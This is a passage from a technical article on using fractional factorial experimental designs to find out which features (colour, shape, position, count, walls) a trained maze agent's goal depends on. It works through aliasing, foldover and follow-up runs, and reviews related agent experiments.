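All five single-feature goals and all ten two-feature goals now produce different responses. Each feature is right in four levels, both features of a pair are right in two, and no two pairs share the same two levels. The aliases remain, but some have changed sign. The estimates for the green-disc agent are 0.5 each for colour and shape and −0.5 for count, as if it avoided single objects.

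Of the sixteen larger goals, only four have their own set of responses:

| Where the agent goes to the object | Goals |
|---|---|
| Three green discs in the corner, brick walls | ABC |
| Three green discs elsewhere, grey walls | ABE |
| One green square in the corner, brick walls | ACD |
| One green square elsewhere, grey walls | ADE |
| One blue disc in the corner, grey walls | BCD, BCE, BDE, CDE, BCDE |
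| Nowhere | ABD, ACE, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, ABCDE |

The group of five comes from the product that kept its plus sign. If three of shape, position, count and walls are right, the fourth is right too. The group of seven comes from the two reversed products. For example, no level has colour, shape and count all right, so an agent that needs all three never goes to the object and produces eight zeros. As in the smaller tests, an agent that can't find its way to anything would produce the same result.

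Colour differs from the other features in this design because it appears in both three-letter products. The design can identify four of the six three-feature goals that include colour, but none of the four that omit it. A tester who suspects shape more than colour should therefore swap the two features in the generators.

Reversing only one generator gives an intermediate result, with 18 sets of responses. If the reversed generator is the one for walls, the plus sign on ABD still makes the pairs from colour, shape and count indistinguishable, but the pairs from the group with position and walls can be told apart.

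### The half-fraction in sixteen levels

With sixteen levels, the tester can fully cross colour, shape, position and count, and set the walls by E = ABCD. The defining relation is I = ABCDE, so every level has an even number of wrong features. The design has resolution V, so each two-feature interaction is aliased only with the interaction of the other three features.

The fifteen estimates for three perfect conjunctive agents are:

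| Estimate | Colour and shape | Colour, shape and position | All except walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + BCDE | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B + ACDE | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C + ABDE | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| D + ABCE | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| E + ABCD | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| AB + CDE | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| AC + BDE | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| BC + ADE | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| DE + ABC | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Each of the other six pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

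The sixteen-level test gives correct results for the green-disc agent. Colour and shape have main effects and interact, and no other feature seems to matter. In the eight-level test with four features, the tester needed heredity to attribute the interaction to colour and shape instead of position and count. The tester doesn't need it here because no other two-feature interaction shares the estimate.

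The main-effect estimates are also correct for the agent with a three-feature goal. Count and walls both have estimated effects of zero, whereas the smaller half-fraction gave count a false effect of 0.25. But the estimated interaction between count and walls is 0.25, even though neither feature affects the agent.

The four-feature agent goes to the object only in the training cell, so all its estimates are 0.125. The other four-feature goals and the five-feature goal give the same data. With a hundred episodes in each level, the standard error is at most 0.025, so even these small effects would be distinguishable from noise.

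### An interaction without main effects

The agent that wants green discs in the corner goes to the object in only two of the sixteen levels. One is the training cell, where count and walls are both right. The other has three green discs in the corner of a brick maze, so count and walls are both wrong. The agent's average response is therefore 2/8 = 0.25 in the levels where the signs of count and walls agree and zero in the levels where they disagree, which looks like an interaction between the two features.

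An analyst who relies on effect hierarchy will attribute this estimate to DE because it involves fewer features than ABC. A standard regression with main effects and two-feature interactions also attributes it to DE, since it has no term for ABC. The regression has sixteen terms, including the average, so it fits the sixteen responses exactly even if that attribution is wrong.

Heredity makes DE an unlikely explanation because neither count nor walls has a main effect. If the two formed a two-feature goal, each would have a main effect of 0.5, as large as their interaction. ABC is much more plausible because its three features all have main effects and every pair of them interacts.

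The analyst can also check the regression's predictions for the sixteen untested levels. In those levels, DE and ABC have opposite signs, so using one in place of the other makes every prediction wrong by 0.25. For six of the levels, including one with a single green square outside the corner in a brick maze, the predicted response is −0.25. The response is a share of episodes and can't be negative, so the analyst can reject the model without assuming heredity.

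The same reasoning applies to every three-feature goal, because each of the ten sets of three features leaves out a different pair. For instance, if shape, position and count have main effects, an apparent interaction between colour and walls points to a goal that requires all three.

The sign is less clear when an agent has other preferences. Suppose the agent needs a green disc in the corner but goes to it slightly more often when the disc is alone. Count then has a small main effect, so weak heredity no longer rules out DE, though strict heredity still does. A real interaction without main effects is also possible if the agent responds more when count and walls both match training or both differ from it.

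Reversing the generator gives I = −ABCDE and changes the false interaction from 0.25 to −0.25. The levels are now those with an odd number of wrong features, so by the earlier proof they also separate every conjunctive goal.

The next table compares the designs for five features. Each family has 31 goals. The last row is a test with five levels, one for each feature, and in each level only that feature is wrong.

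| Design | Levels | Conjunctive goals: different sets of responses | Either-or goals: different sets of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = ABD = ACE = BCDE | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| One three-letter product reversed | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Both three-letter products reversed | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| I = ABCDE | 16 | 26 | 31 |
| I = −ABCDE | 16 | 31 | 26 |
| One wrong feature in each level | 5 | 31 | 6 |

A tester who is certain that the goal is a perfect conjunction needs only the five-level test. But any agent with an either-or goal of two or more features would succeed in all five levels. The test also estimates each feature's effect from a single level, so one badly drawn object could lead the tester to infer the wrong goal. A quarter-fraction estimates each main effect by comparing four levels with four others.

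### Quarter-fractions for six, seven and eight features

*A Catalogue of Two-level and Three-level Fractional Factorial Designs with Small Runs* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 1993) lists designs that a tester can look up instead of searching for generators. Its first entries for quarter-fractions have minimum aberration, a criterion for choosing between designs of the same resolution. The better design has fewer products of the shortest length. If the numbers are equal, the comparison moves to the next length.

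The next table adds the five-feature design and gives all the generators in letters. The last two columns, calculated from the products, give the number of different sets of responses the conjunctive goals produce when all the signs are plus and when the tester reverses the best two of the three products.

| Features | Levels | Generators | Resolution | Clear two-feature interactions | Conjunctive goals | Plus signs | Best signs |
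|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | D = AB, E = AC | III | 0 of 10 | 31 | 12 | 21 |
| 6 | 16 | E = ABC, F = ABD | IV | 0 of 15 | 63 | 33 | 45 |
| 7 | 32 | F = ABC, G = ABDE | IV | 15 of 21 | 127 | 78 | 102 |
| 8 | 64 | G = ABCD, H = ABEF | V | 28 of 28 | 255 | 180 | 223 |

A quarter-fraction of eight features reaches the same resolution as a half-fraction of five, but it needs 64 levels, and few testers would build that many by hand. A quarter-fraction becomes more informative with each added feature partly because each one doubles the number of levels.

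Chen and colleagues point out that resolution and minimum aberration both assume effect hierarchy. They consider minimum aberration a generally good measure unless a case grossly violates that assumption, as a perfect conjunction does.

Resolution still matters for conjunctive goals, but for a different reason. If all the signs are plus and an agent's goal includes every feature in a product except one, the missing feature is right whenever the others are, so the tester can't tell whether the agent needs it. The shortest product has R letters, where R is the resolution, so the smallest goals with this problem have R − 1 features. Any conjunctive goal with at most R − 2 features therefore produces its own set of responses. The limit is one feature at resolution III, two at IV and three at V.

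Reversing the signs of the right products raises the limit to two features for the five-feature design, three for the seven-feature design and four for the eight-feature design. The limit stays at two for the six-feature design, where all three products have four letters and one must keep its plus sign.

The catalogue doesn't help with this choice. Chen and colleagues treat two designs as essentially the same if relabelling factors or changing signs turns one into the other, so they list only one. In a goal test, however, a change of sign can raise the number of different results from 12 to 21.

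The choice of signs can change which design is better. For seven features, Chen and colleagues compare the minimum-aberration design in the table with another that has the products ABCF, ADEG and BCDEFG. Both have resolution IV, but the second has two four-letter products instead of one, so six pairs of two-feature interactions share an estimate instead of three. With plus signs, the second design is also worse for conjunctive goals, giving 73 different sets of responses while the first gives 78. When the signs of its two four-letter products are reversed, the second gives 107, while the first gives at most 102. The four-letter products then rule out only a few combinations, and the only product with a plus sign has six letters.

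Chen and colleagues themselves recommend looking beyond these rankings when an experimenter has particular interactions in mind. In their six-factor example, a resolution III design can estimate a set of nine two-factor interactions separately from one another and from the main effects, but the minimum-aberration design, which has resolution IV, can't. The example assumes that all other two-factor interactions are negligible, so it suits a tester who already has a short list of suspected pairs.

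### Ten factors in a study of learning bidders

Researchers have used a regular fraction in experiments on reinforcement-learning agents, though not to vary the features of a goal. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, used one to find out what affects a seller's revenue when the bidders are Q-learning algorithms, which keep updating their estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

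Each of the ten factors had two values. Four were features of the market: the number of bidders, the reserve price, whether bidders saw the previous winning bid, and whether the winner paid their own bid or the second-highest one. The other six were settings of the algorithm, such as the learning rate, how it explored new bids, and the discount factor, which is the weight on future rewards. The ten factors have 1,024 possible combinations. Rawat simulated 512 of them twice each, with 100,000 auctions per simulation.

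Rawat changed the conditions under which new agents learned, so this is not a goal test, which changes what an already trained agent encounters. The bidders' reward was always their profit. Rawat also treated each simulation as a black box and did not investigate whether low bids came from coordination or from poor learning.

Going from two bidders to four raised the seller's revenue by 21.3% of its overall mean, the largest effect in the experiment. The discount factor and the way the agents updated their estimates had the next largest effects. The payment rule had almost no main effect, with average revenues of 0.819 under one rule and 0.813 under the other. But it interacted with all three of these factors, so an analyst who looked only at main effects would have dropped a factor that mattered.

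Rawat ran five more experiments with full crossings, four of them with other kinds of bidding algorithm. The number of bidders had the largest effect on revenue in all the experiments without budgets, and the size of the budget had the largest effect in the two with budgets. Sellers earned more from second-price auctions when the bidders were contextual bandits, which learn the value of each bid from the current situation, and more from first-price auctions when the bidders were managing a budget.

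Rawat describes the half-fraction as resolution V. For a half-fraction, which has only one product, this would mean a product of five letters. The usual choice is the product of all the letters, which for ten factors gives resolution X:

| | Five-letter product | Ten-letter product |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | V | X |
| Lowest-order alias of a main effect | Four-factor interaction | Nine-factor interaction |
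| Lowest-order alias of a two-factor interaction | Three-factor interaction | Eight-factor interaction |
| Two-factor interactions aliased with three-factor ones | 10 of 45 | None |

The label "resolution V" doesn't show which product the simulations used, since an author might use it to mean at least V. If they used the five-letter product, the design had much lower resolution than the other version, which needs the same 512 combinations.

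The difference matters because Rawat assumes that three-factor interactions are negligible and justifies this by effect sparsity. Sparsity doesn't require the active effects to be of low order, so the assumption is one of effect hierarchy. The two-factor estimates wouldn't need this assumption if the product had ten letters, but ten of those estimates would need it if the product had five.

The experiment also provides evidence against the assumption. Rawat ran every combination twice, which allowed a test of whether the main effects and two-factor interactions explained the differences between combinations. They did not for either revenue or price volatility (p < 0.0001), so some higher-order interactions must be active. The same 1,024 simulations could have covered the full crossing once, which would have removed the aliasing but would not have allowed this comparison between repeated runs.

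Here too, two factors interacted although neither had a significant main effect on the outcomes. The effect of the exploration method on price volatility and on revenue over the whole simulation depended on whether bidders saw the previous winning bid. Rawat reports that a regression method that drops weak terms never kept an interaction after dropping its main effects, and takes this as confirmation of heredity. Both results can be true, because that method may keep a main effect too small to be significant.

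If the product had five letters and included both factors, their apparent interaction could be a three-factor interaction among the other three. If it had ten letters, the only alias would involve the eight remaining factors, and the interaction would almost certainly be real. It would also make sense, because how an agent explores may well matter more when it has more to observe. In that case, the experiment would be an example of learning agents breaking strict heredity, and a tester who sees the same pattern in a goal test should check whether a three-feature interaction explains it before accepting it as a two-feature interaction.

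## A full crossing of colour and shape in 298 agents

The worked designs use invented agents, whose goals are tidier than training is likely to produce. The best evidence on how real agents combine two features comes from Brown and Young, whose tests counted "neither" as an outcome. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each agent on all 24 combinations of four colours and six shapes.

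The training goals were black, red or blue, and each was a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The tests added the colour green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. Every maze was an 8 × 8 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The four colours and six shapes give 24 objects, which make 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 in total. Each object belongs to 23 pairs, so it appears in 2,300 of those episodes.

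Shape usually had more influence than colour. In the yellow-line test colour mostly had more, though that depended on the colour channel an agent used. Influence also varied among individual colours and shapes. In the model Brown and Young fitted, the strength of a feature ranged from 8.9 for a cross to 1.4 for a hollow diamond, with blue at 4.8 and black at 1.6. An effect of shape measured with crosses may therefore be much smaller with another shape.

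Many of the agents were trained on one goal and then another, and they often kept responding to features that only the first goal had. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red more, and it valued the second goal's shape less than it would have after training on that goal alone. A tester who lists only the latest goal's features may leave out one that the agent still pursues.

### How far the preferences add up

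Brown and Young model an agent's choices by giving each object a value v, with zero as the value of reaching neither. The chance that the agent reaches the first of two objects is then e^v₁/(e^v₁ + e^v₂ + 1). They fitted the values in two ways. In the additive version, each agent has one number per colour and one per shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. In the other version, each object's value is fitted separately.

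They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each pair of objects, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three outcomes, where p is the observed share and q is the predicted share. It is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Numbers fitted per agent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Colour value plus shape value | 10 | 0.1247 |
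| Separate value for each object | 24 | 0.0921 |

Separate values reduce the loss by 0.2758 compared with random prediction. The additive values reduce it by 0.2432, which is 88% as much.

That percentage makes additivity look stronger than it is, because the random prediction assumes that every agent reaches neither object a third of the time. When Brown and Young left out "neither" and scored only the choice between the two objects, the random prediction's loss was 0.1423. At least 0.2256 of the original 0.3679, or 61%, must therefore come from errors in predicting how often the agents reach either object. A single number per agent that doesn't depend on colour or shape could correct some of that, so the additive share of what the agents prefer may be well below 88%.

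The remaining gap between the two fits is 0.0326, which equals the extra loss from predicting 50% when the true share is about 63%, so the interactions aren't trivial. Only nine of the ten additive numbers are free, because adding the same amount to every colour and subtracting it from every shape changes no object's value. The version with a separate value for each object has fifteen more free numbers, one for each independent interaction between the four colours and six shapes.

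A model with more parameters always fits somewhat better, but noise explains little of this gap. If the additive model were correct, fifteen extra parameters would reduce the average loss by about 15/(2 × 100 × 276) = 0.0003. The reduction due to noise should be larger than this, because sampling error alone would leave a loss of about 0.01, and even the separate values leave 0.0921, about nine times as much. Scaling the reduction up by nine still gives only 0.0025. Some of the gap could instead come from a flaw in the choice formula that the extra values compensate for. For instance, the formula does not account for an agent running into one object on its way to the other.

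The average loss also doesn't show the sign of the interactions, so it can't distinguish conjunctive goals from either-or goals. It doesn't show whether most agents have small interactions or a few have large ones, either. Both could be worked out from the test records. For an agent trained on a red cross, there are three other colours and five other shapes, which make fifteen two-by-two crossings with the red cross in one corner. Each gives one estimate of the interaction.

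### Pairs of features in a model of training

Brown and Young mainly aimed to predict an agent's preferences from its training. Their model simulates training using a handful of numbers instead of the millions in the network. Each simulated step raises the value of the goal's colour and shape, and a table of fitted constants determines how fast each feature gains value. The model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another, which they call feature confusion.

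They tried a "quadratic" version that treats a pair such as "red and cross" as a feature in its own right. It had a higher loss than their main model, 0.1605 against 0.1513, which might suggest that interactions make the predictions worse. But they removed feature confusion from the quadratic version to limit the number of parameters, so the two models differ in two ways at once. The models form a crossing of their own, with one cell missing:

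| | Single features only | Single features and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without feature confusion | 0.1765 | 0.1605 |
| With feature confusion | 0.1513 | No model |

The fair comparison is along the top row, where adding pairs reduces the loss by 0.0160. Adding pairs also reduces the average loss for agents left out of the fitting, from 0.1786 to 0.1637. The reduction is smaller, from 0.2069 to 0.2009, when models fitted to agents with one training goal predict agents with two.

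Even the top row isn't a clean test of interactions, because the quadratic version also includes the square of each feature, which equals the feature itself since every feature is 0 or 1. Part of the improvement could come from these duplicates, which let a feature's starting value vary separately from the speed at which it gains value. When "neither" is left out, the quadratic version has the higher loss, 0.0856 against 0.0823, although it picks the preferred object slightly more often. The pairs or the duplicates seem to help mainly in predicting how often an agent reaches anything.

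### Additive values and conjunctive behaviour

The values in these models are log-odds, so an agent whose values add exactly can still look conjunctive on the probability scale, as the earlier agent near the floor did. Many of the 298 agents may behave like this, because most objects had negative values on average. A good additive fit is therefore weak evidence against conjunctive behaviour, but better evidence that agents usually respond to each feature separately to some degree, which is roughly what heredity requires.

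Each agent also had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed alone can change which feature an agent prefers. When a model predicts preferences from training history, a preference that came from the seed will look like a failure of the model. This problem doesn't affect the 88%, because both fits behind that figure describe how each agent behaved after training.

### Training that requires both features

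Training does little to favour learning a conjunction if one feature is enough to earn the reward. Some of Brown and Young's agents trained with a distractor, a second object in the maze that was not the goal. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red diamond, an agent can succeed by pursuing crosses. If the distractor is a blue cross, the agent can pursue red things, and if the distractor is a blue diamond, either feature is enough. As Brown and Young describe the training, each stage had at most one kind of distractor, so no stage required both features.

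Training with both the red diamond and the blue cross as distractors would make both features necessary. Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, trained agents in this kind of setting. Each agent received an instruction such as "red sphere" and entered a room with that object and three others. It earned 10 points for reaching the right object and lost 3 for touching a wrong one. The agents needed about 67,000 episodes to master 20 combinations of colour and shape, and about 95,000 to also succeed with five combinations that were never training targets.

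Success with new combinations suggests that the agents had learned to use colour and shape separately and then combine them. Even so, the incentive to use both words may have been weak. Suppose the three wrong objects were random draws from the other 24 combinations and touching one didn't end the episode. An agent that used only the colour word would then touch an average of 0.25 wrong objects per episode. If it made no other mistakes, it would earn an average of 10 − 0.75 = 9.25 points, which is above the average of 9 at which Lin and colleagues counted a task as learned.

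Lin and colleagues also had a task called "Color OR Shape", in which the instruction named only one feature and the agent had to ignore the other. Despite its name, this task trains single-feature goals, not the either-or goals discussed here. Farama Foundation's *Pickup Dist*, a standard training environment, identifies an object by its type, its colour or both, and so mixes single-feature and two-feature tasks.

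None of these tasks forces an agent to have a strictly conjunctive goal, because the right object is always available. An agent that gives one point for red and one for spheres, then goes to the object with the most points, will never pick a wrong one. But it may well go to a red cube if that is the only object there. To train a strict conjunction, the designer has to include mazes without the right object and penalize the agent for touching objects that match only the colour or only the shape. Training must include both kinds of partial match.

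### Levels, episodes and precision

Brown and Young tested every combination instead of a fraction, and lost no precision by doing so. Suppose a tester runs T episodes, divided equally among N test levels. Each effect is a difference between two means of T/2 episodes, so if one episode has variance σ², the standard error of the effect is √(2σ²/T + 2σ²/T) = 2σ/√T, which doesn't depend on N.

N has dropped out. The next table divides 1,600 episodes among different numbers of levels, using the largest possible σ, 0.5.

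| Test levels | Episodes in each | Standard error of an effect | Standard error of one level's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50 | 0.025 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

For the same total number of episodes, a fraction estimates the response at each level more precisely than the full crossing, but it doesn't estimate effects more precisely. A tester who halves the number of levels and keeps the same number of episodes in each uses half as many episodes, but the standard error grows by 41%. The same happens if the tester runs the full crossing with half as many episodes per level. So a fraction saves the work of building levels but adds aliases.

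Using more levels can improve precision when individual levels have faults, such as an object that blends into one background. If these faults shift each level's response by a random amount with standard deviation τ, they add 4τ²/N to the variance of an effect estimated from N levels. With τ = 0.1 and 1,600 episodes, the standard error is 0.075 for eight levels and 0.043 for 32. A fault tied to a feature's value, such as a square that is hard to see everywhere, doesn't average out.

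The number of episodes a tester needs depends mostly on how many features the goal has. For the effects of a perfect conjunction to be four times the largest possible standard error, the test needs 64 episodes in total for a goal with two features, 256 for three, 1,024 for four and 4,096 for five. These totals are conservative, because σ is well below 0.5 in levels where the agent nearly always or nearly never goes to the object.

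### Cheap mazes and expensive runs

In a generated maze, a new test level usually needs only a line of code and perhaps a new picture. Brown and Young needed four colours and six outlines for their 24 objects. Running the levels also takes little compute. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent for 10 million steps, and a trained agent took about four steps to reach an object. At that pace, a thousand episodes in each of 32 levels would take 128,000 steps, or 1.3% of training. An agent with a conjunctive goal would wander in most levels, but even at 96 steps per episode, the average for a random agent, the test would take about 3 million steps.

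Training enough agents to draw conclusions about a training procedure takes most of the compute. Training a hundred agents takes about 67 GPU hours in the simplified mazes and about 4,000 in the original ones, and using fewer test levels doesn't reduce this. A tester whose mazes are generated therefore has little reason to use a fractional test for four or five features.

Agents built on large language models cost much more to run. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, model data from a word game. They told the agents what to optimize, so they weren't testing goals. They varied the agent, task, measure of success, amount of training data, requested reasoning effort and part of the data held back for scoring. The last two factors had three values each and the other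 four had two, which makes 144 combinations.

He and colleagues ran each combination once, citing cost, and 140 of the runs were valid. The median run cost $0.60 with Codex, estimated from list prices, and $4.19 with Claude Code. At those medians, the whole experiment would cost about $345, although the most expensive run took over 70 minutes and cost more than $33.

He and colleagues could have run half of the combinations twice for about the same money, as Rawat did with the learning bidders. The standard errors would have been similar, and the repeats would have shown how much the result varies between runs with the same settings. But they analysed each combination of agent, task and measure separately, with 18 runs in each. The obvious half-fraction ties the amount of training data to the product of those three factors, so each group would have had only one amount of data, and they couldn't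 have compared the two amounts within a group. Even with the full crossing, 18 runs were few. After correction for multiple tests, none of the eight groups showed a significant effect of reasoning effort in a test of all eight outcomes together.

A goal test with such agents would require building levels and running episodes, and a fraction reduces only the number of levels. At $4.19 an episode, the 256 episodes for a three-feature conjunction cost about $1,070 in any design. But if a researcher needs a day to build and check each level, the half-fraction for five features saves 16 days of work. Fractions could also save work in physical tests with robots, because someone has to set up every scene.

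A fraction is also the only option when the tester can't run one episode per combination. With five features and only sixteen runs available, a tester could run the half-fraction once, but the standard error could be as high as 0.25, which is the size of every effect in a three-feature conjunction. Sixteen runs would be enough only if the agent behaves almost the same way every time, and the tester can't know whether it does after running each level once.

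## Extra test levels that separate aliased goals

Suppose a tester has run the eight-level quarter-fraction for five features, with D = AB and E = AC. The agent went to the object in only two levels, the training cell and a brick maze with a single green disc outside the corner.

As before, four conjunctive goals fit this result: green discs (AB), single green objects (AD), single discs (BD) and single green discs (ABD). The first eight levels would have been enough to identify nine of the 31 possible conjunctive goals, but identifying this one takes more levels.

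### Reversing every sign

The traditional remedy is a foldover, which ReliaSoft describes as adding a second fraction of the same size with all the signs reversed. This changes the sign of any product with an odd number of letters and leaves the others unchanged. ABD and ACE therefore become minus in the added levels, while BCDE stays plus. Only BCDE is constant across all sixteen levels, so the defining relation is I = BCDE and the resolution rises from III to IV.

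The added levels are the quarter-fraction with D = −AB and E = −AC, in which the four remaining goals all give different responses. If the agent wants green discs, the two sets of estimates combine like this:

| Feature | First eight levels | Added eight levels | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | A = 0.5 | BD = 0 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | B = 0.5 | AD = 0 |
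| Count | 0.5 | −0.5 | D = 0 | AB = 0.5 |

The apparent effect of count was really the interaction between colour and shape.

A foldover is less reliable for a three-feature goal. ABD is plus in the first eight levels and minus in the added ones, so the interaction of colour, shape and count appears only as a difference between the averages of the two batches. An agent that wants single green discs has an average response of 0.25 in the first batch and zero in the second. Factory experimenters often treat such a difference as a change in conditions and remove it from the analysis, which would remove the interaction too. A trained agent doesn't change between batches if nobody retrains it, but the simulator might. Running the training cell again with the second batch would check for a change in the simulator.

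The sixteen levels together produce 23 different sets of responses for the 31 conjunctive goals. The half-fraction with I = −ABCDE separates all 31 with the same number of levels, so a tester who expects to need sixteen should start with that design.

*Foldover in 2^(K−p) Designs* (Sankaran, 2021) also describes reversing a single factor. Reversing colour alone adds the same eight levels as reversing every factor, because colour is in both three-letter products. Reversing count alone leaves I = ACE across the sixteen levels. The resolution stays at III, but shape, count and all their two-feature interactions are no longer aliased with main effects or other two-feature interactions. This separates the four goals here, but the 31 goals give only 19 different sets of responses.

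### Half of the second fraction

Semifolding adds only half of the foldover, which here means four levels. According to Deldossi and Nai Ruscone (2020), in *R Package OBsMD for Follow-Up Designs in an Objective Bayesian Framework*, experimenters usually keep the runs in which a prominent factor has its desirable value. Colour is prominent in this example, so the tester might keep the four levels with green objects. Keeping the four with objects in the corner works better:

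| Levels kept | Green discs | Single green objects | Single discs | Single green discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green objects only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Objects in the corner only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the test uses only green objects, the tester never finds out whether the agent would go to a single blue disc, so two goals still can't be told apart. None of the remaining goals involves position, so the tester can hold it fixed and vary colour, shape and count.

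ReliaSoft describes a follow-up that varies even less. A manufacturer of automobile fuel cones found an interaction that could have come from either of two pairs of factors. The factors in one pair had no significant main effects, so the manufacturer ran a small experiment on those two alone, found no interaction, and attributed the original effect to the other pair.

The tester could similarly cross colour and shape while keeping the other features at their training values. This needs only three new levels, because the fourth combination is the one used in training. But every level would contain a single object, so the test could not separate the goal of reaching green discs from the goal of reaching single green discs. A follow-up has to vary every feature that is still in doubt.

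### Choosing levels where the goals disagree

Three added levels can separate all four goals if the tester chooses them from the goals' predictions. These predictions differ only when exactly two of colour, shape and count are right, and in each such case only one goal predicts success. The tester can therefore use one level with three green discs, one with a single green square and one with a single blue disc, all placed in the corner of a grey maze. Success on any level identifies the goal, and failure on all three means the goal is single green discs. If the four goals are equally likely and the tester stops at the first success, the follow-up takes 2.25 levels on average.

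Meyer, Steinberg and Box proposed a general version of this approach in 1996. Barrios Zamudio (2023), in *Using the BsMD Package for Bayesian Screening and Model Discrimination*, gives their criterion:

MD = Σ P(Mᵢ) P(Mⱼ) I(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

P(Mᵢ) is the probability of model i after the first experiment, and pᵢ is what that model predicts for the new runs. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when two predictions differ greatly. The experimenter chooses the runs with the largest MD.

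Suppose the agent reaches an object that fits its goal in 90% of episodes and any other object in 10%. With four equally likely goals, one episode in a level with two of the three features right has an MD of 6/16 × 0.8 × ln 9 = 0.66. An episode in a level with only one feature right, or all three, has an MD of zero.

Choosing episodes by MD alone can leave some goals unseparated. When each goal predicts a fixed response, the MD of a set of episodes is the sum of their individual MDs. Three hundred episodes with a green square therefore score as well as a hundred in each of the three levels, even though they would never separate green discs from single discs. The tester can avoid this by recalculating the probabilities after each level, or by checking that every pair of goals predicts different responses in at least one level.

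Barrios Zamudio's example is a chemical reactor with five factors and all 32 runs available. The analysis begins with only eight of them, the quarter-fraction D = AB and E = AC. The results resemble the agent's. The response was 93 and 82 in the two runs where A, B and D were all at plus, and between 44 and 70 in the other six. The estimated main effects are 12.25 for A, 20.25 for B and 13.25 for D, so any two of these factors might together be responsible for the high responses.

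The criterion selected four more runs, each with exactly two of A, B and D at the plus level. The response was 94 in the run with B and D at plus, and between 45 and 61 in the other three. The next table gives the probability that each factor is active, before and after these runs.

| Factor | After 8 runs | After 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.271 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.938 |
| C | 0.172 | 0.199 |
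| D | 0.291 | 0.873 |
| E | 0.170 | 0.647 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the analysis also raised a setting for the expected size of effects from 0.40 to 1.20. But the complete data from all 32 runs support the conclusion. The response averages 87 when B and D are both at plus and between 54 and 63 otherwise. The main effect of A is −1.4, so nearly all of its original estimate came from aliases. In a second version of the analysis, the program chose the added runs one at a time, and B and D already stood out after three added runs.

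Deldossi and Nai Ruscone use a version of the method that doesn't need the effect-size setting. Their example is a metal-cutting experiment with six factors and sixteen runs. Two models each had a probability of 0.329. Both included coolant and direction of cut, but one added depth of cut and the other added number of cuts. After four more runs, the model with number of cuts had a probability of 0.800.

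Deldossi and Nai Ruscone describe the design as resolution IV, but depth and number of cuts have the same sign in all sixteen runs they list. These two main effects are therefore completely aliased, which is worse than ordinary aliasing between interactions and makes the design resolution II. The method still worked because it uses the runs, not the stated resolution, and the two factors differ in three of the four runs it added. A goal tester should check the list of levels before trusting a stated resolution.

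Both programs normally treat the interaction between two active factors as active too. This fits a conjunctive goal and an either-or goal equally well. A high probability for colour and shape shows that both matter, but the tester still has to look at the responses to see whether the agent needs both.

### Effects under a condition

Conditional main effects can sometimes separate aliased effects without any new runs. Wu introduced this method in *Post-Fisherian Experimentation* (2014), and Su and Wu developed it into rules for data analysis in 2017. In *Discussion* (2018), Peng describes its appeal as saving the money and time that more runs would require.

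The conditional main effect of colour is A + AB with the training shape, written A|B+, and A − AB with the other shape, written A|B−. For an agent that wants green discs, A|B+ is 1 and A|B− is 0. These values fit a conjunction well, because colour has its full effect when the shape is right and no effect when it is wrong.

When the goal has more features, conditioning on just one of them isn't enough. If the agent wants green discs in the corner, the effect of colour among discs (A|B+) is only 0.5, because half of the discs are outside the corner, where colour makes no difference. The effect is 1 only among discs in the corner. In general, a required feature has an effect of 1 when every other required feature has the value the agent wants.

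Su and Wu's first rule applies when an analysis finds a main effect A and an interaction AB of similar size. The analyst replaces both with A|B+ if they have the same sign, or with A|B− if their signs are opposite. *cmenet*, a set of slides by Wu, illustrates the rule with an injection-moulding experiment on six factors in sixteen runs. The outcome was the shrinkage of the moulded parts, A was pressure and B was screw speed.

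| Model | Terms and p-values | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effects | B: 2.4 × 10⁻⁹; A: 5.4 × 10⁻⁵; AB: 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 96.2% |
| Conditional effect | B: 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰; A given B+: 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 96.1% |

The second model explains almost as much with one fewer term and has a simpler interpretation, which is that pressure affects shrinkage at high screw speed but not at low speed. A formula in the slides gives the conditional effect as half of A + AB, which contradicts the slides' own definition. The smaller p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because the analyst chose the new term after seeing the results. Screw speed also had a larger main effect than pressure, so this isn't a perfect conjunction, in which the two would be equal.

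The interaction AB was also aliased with CE. The selected terms included no main effect of C or E, so AB was already the more plausible of the two under the heredity principle. The new model is consistent with choosing AB but adds no independent evidence for it.

The method fails completely for the agent in the quarter-fraction. Because D = AB, colour and count have the same sign whenever the object is a disc, so the effects of colour and count among discs come from the same comparison of levels. The same is true of shape and count among green objects, and of colour and shape among single objects. Both effects in each pair equal 1, so the four goals stay tied.

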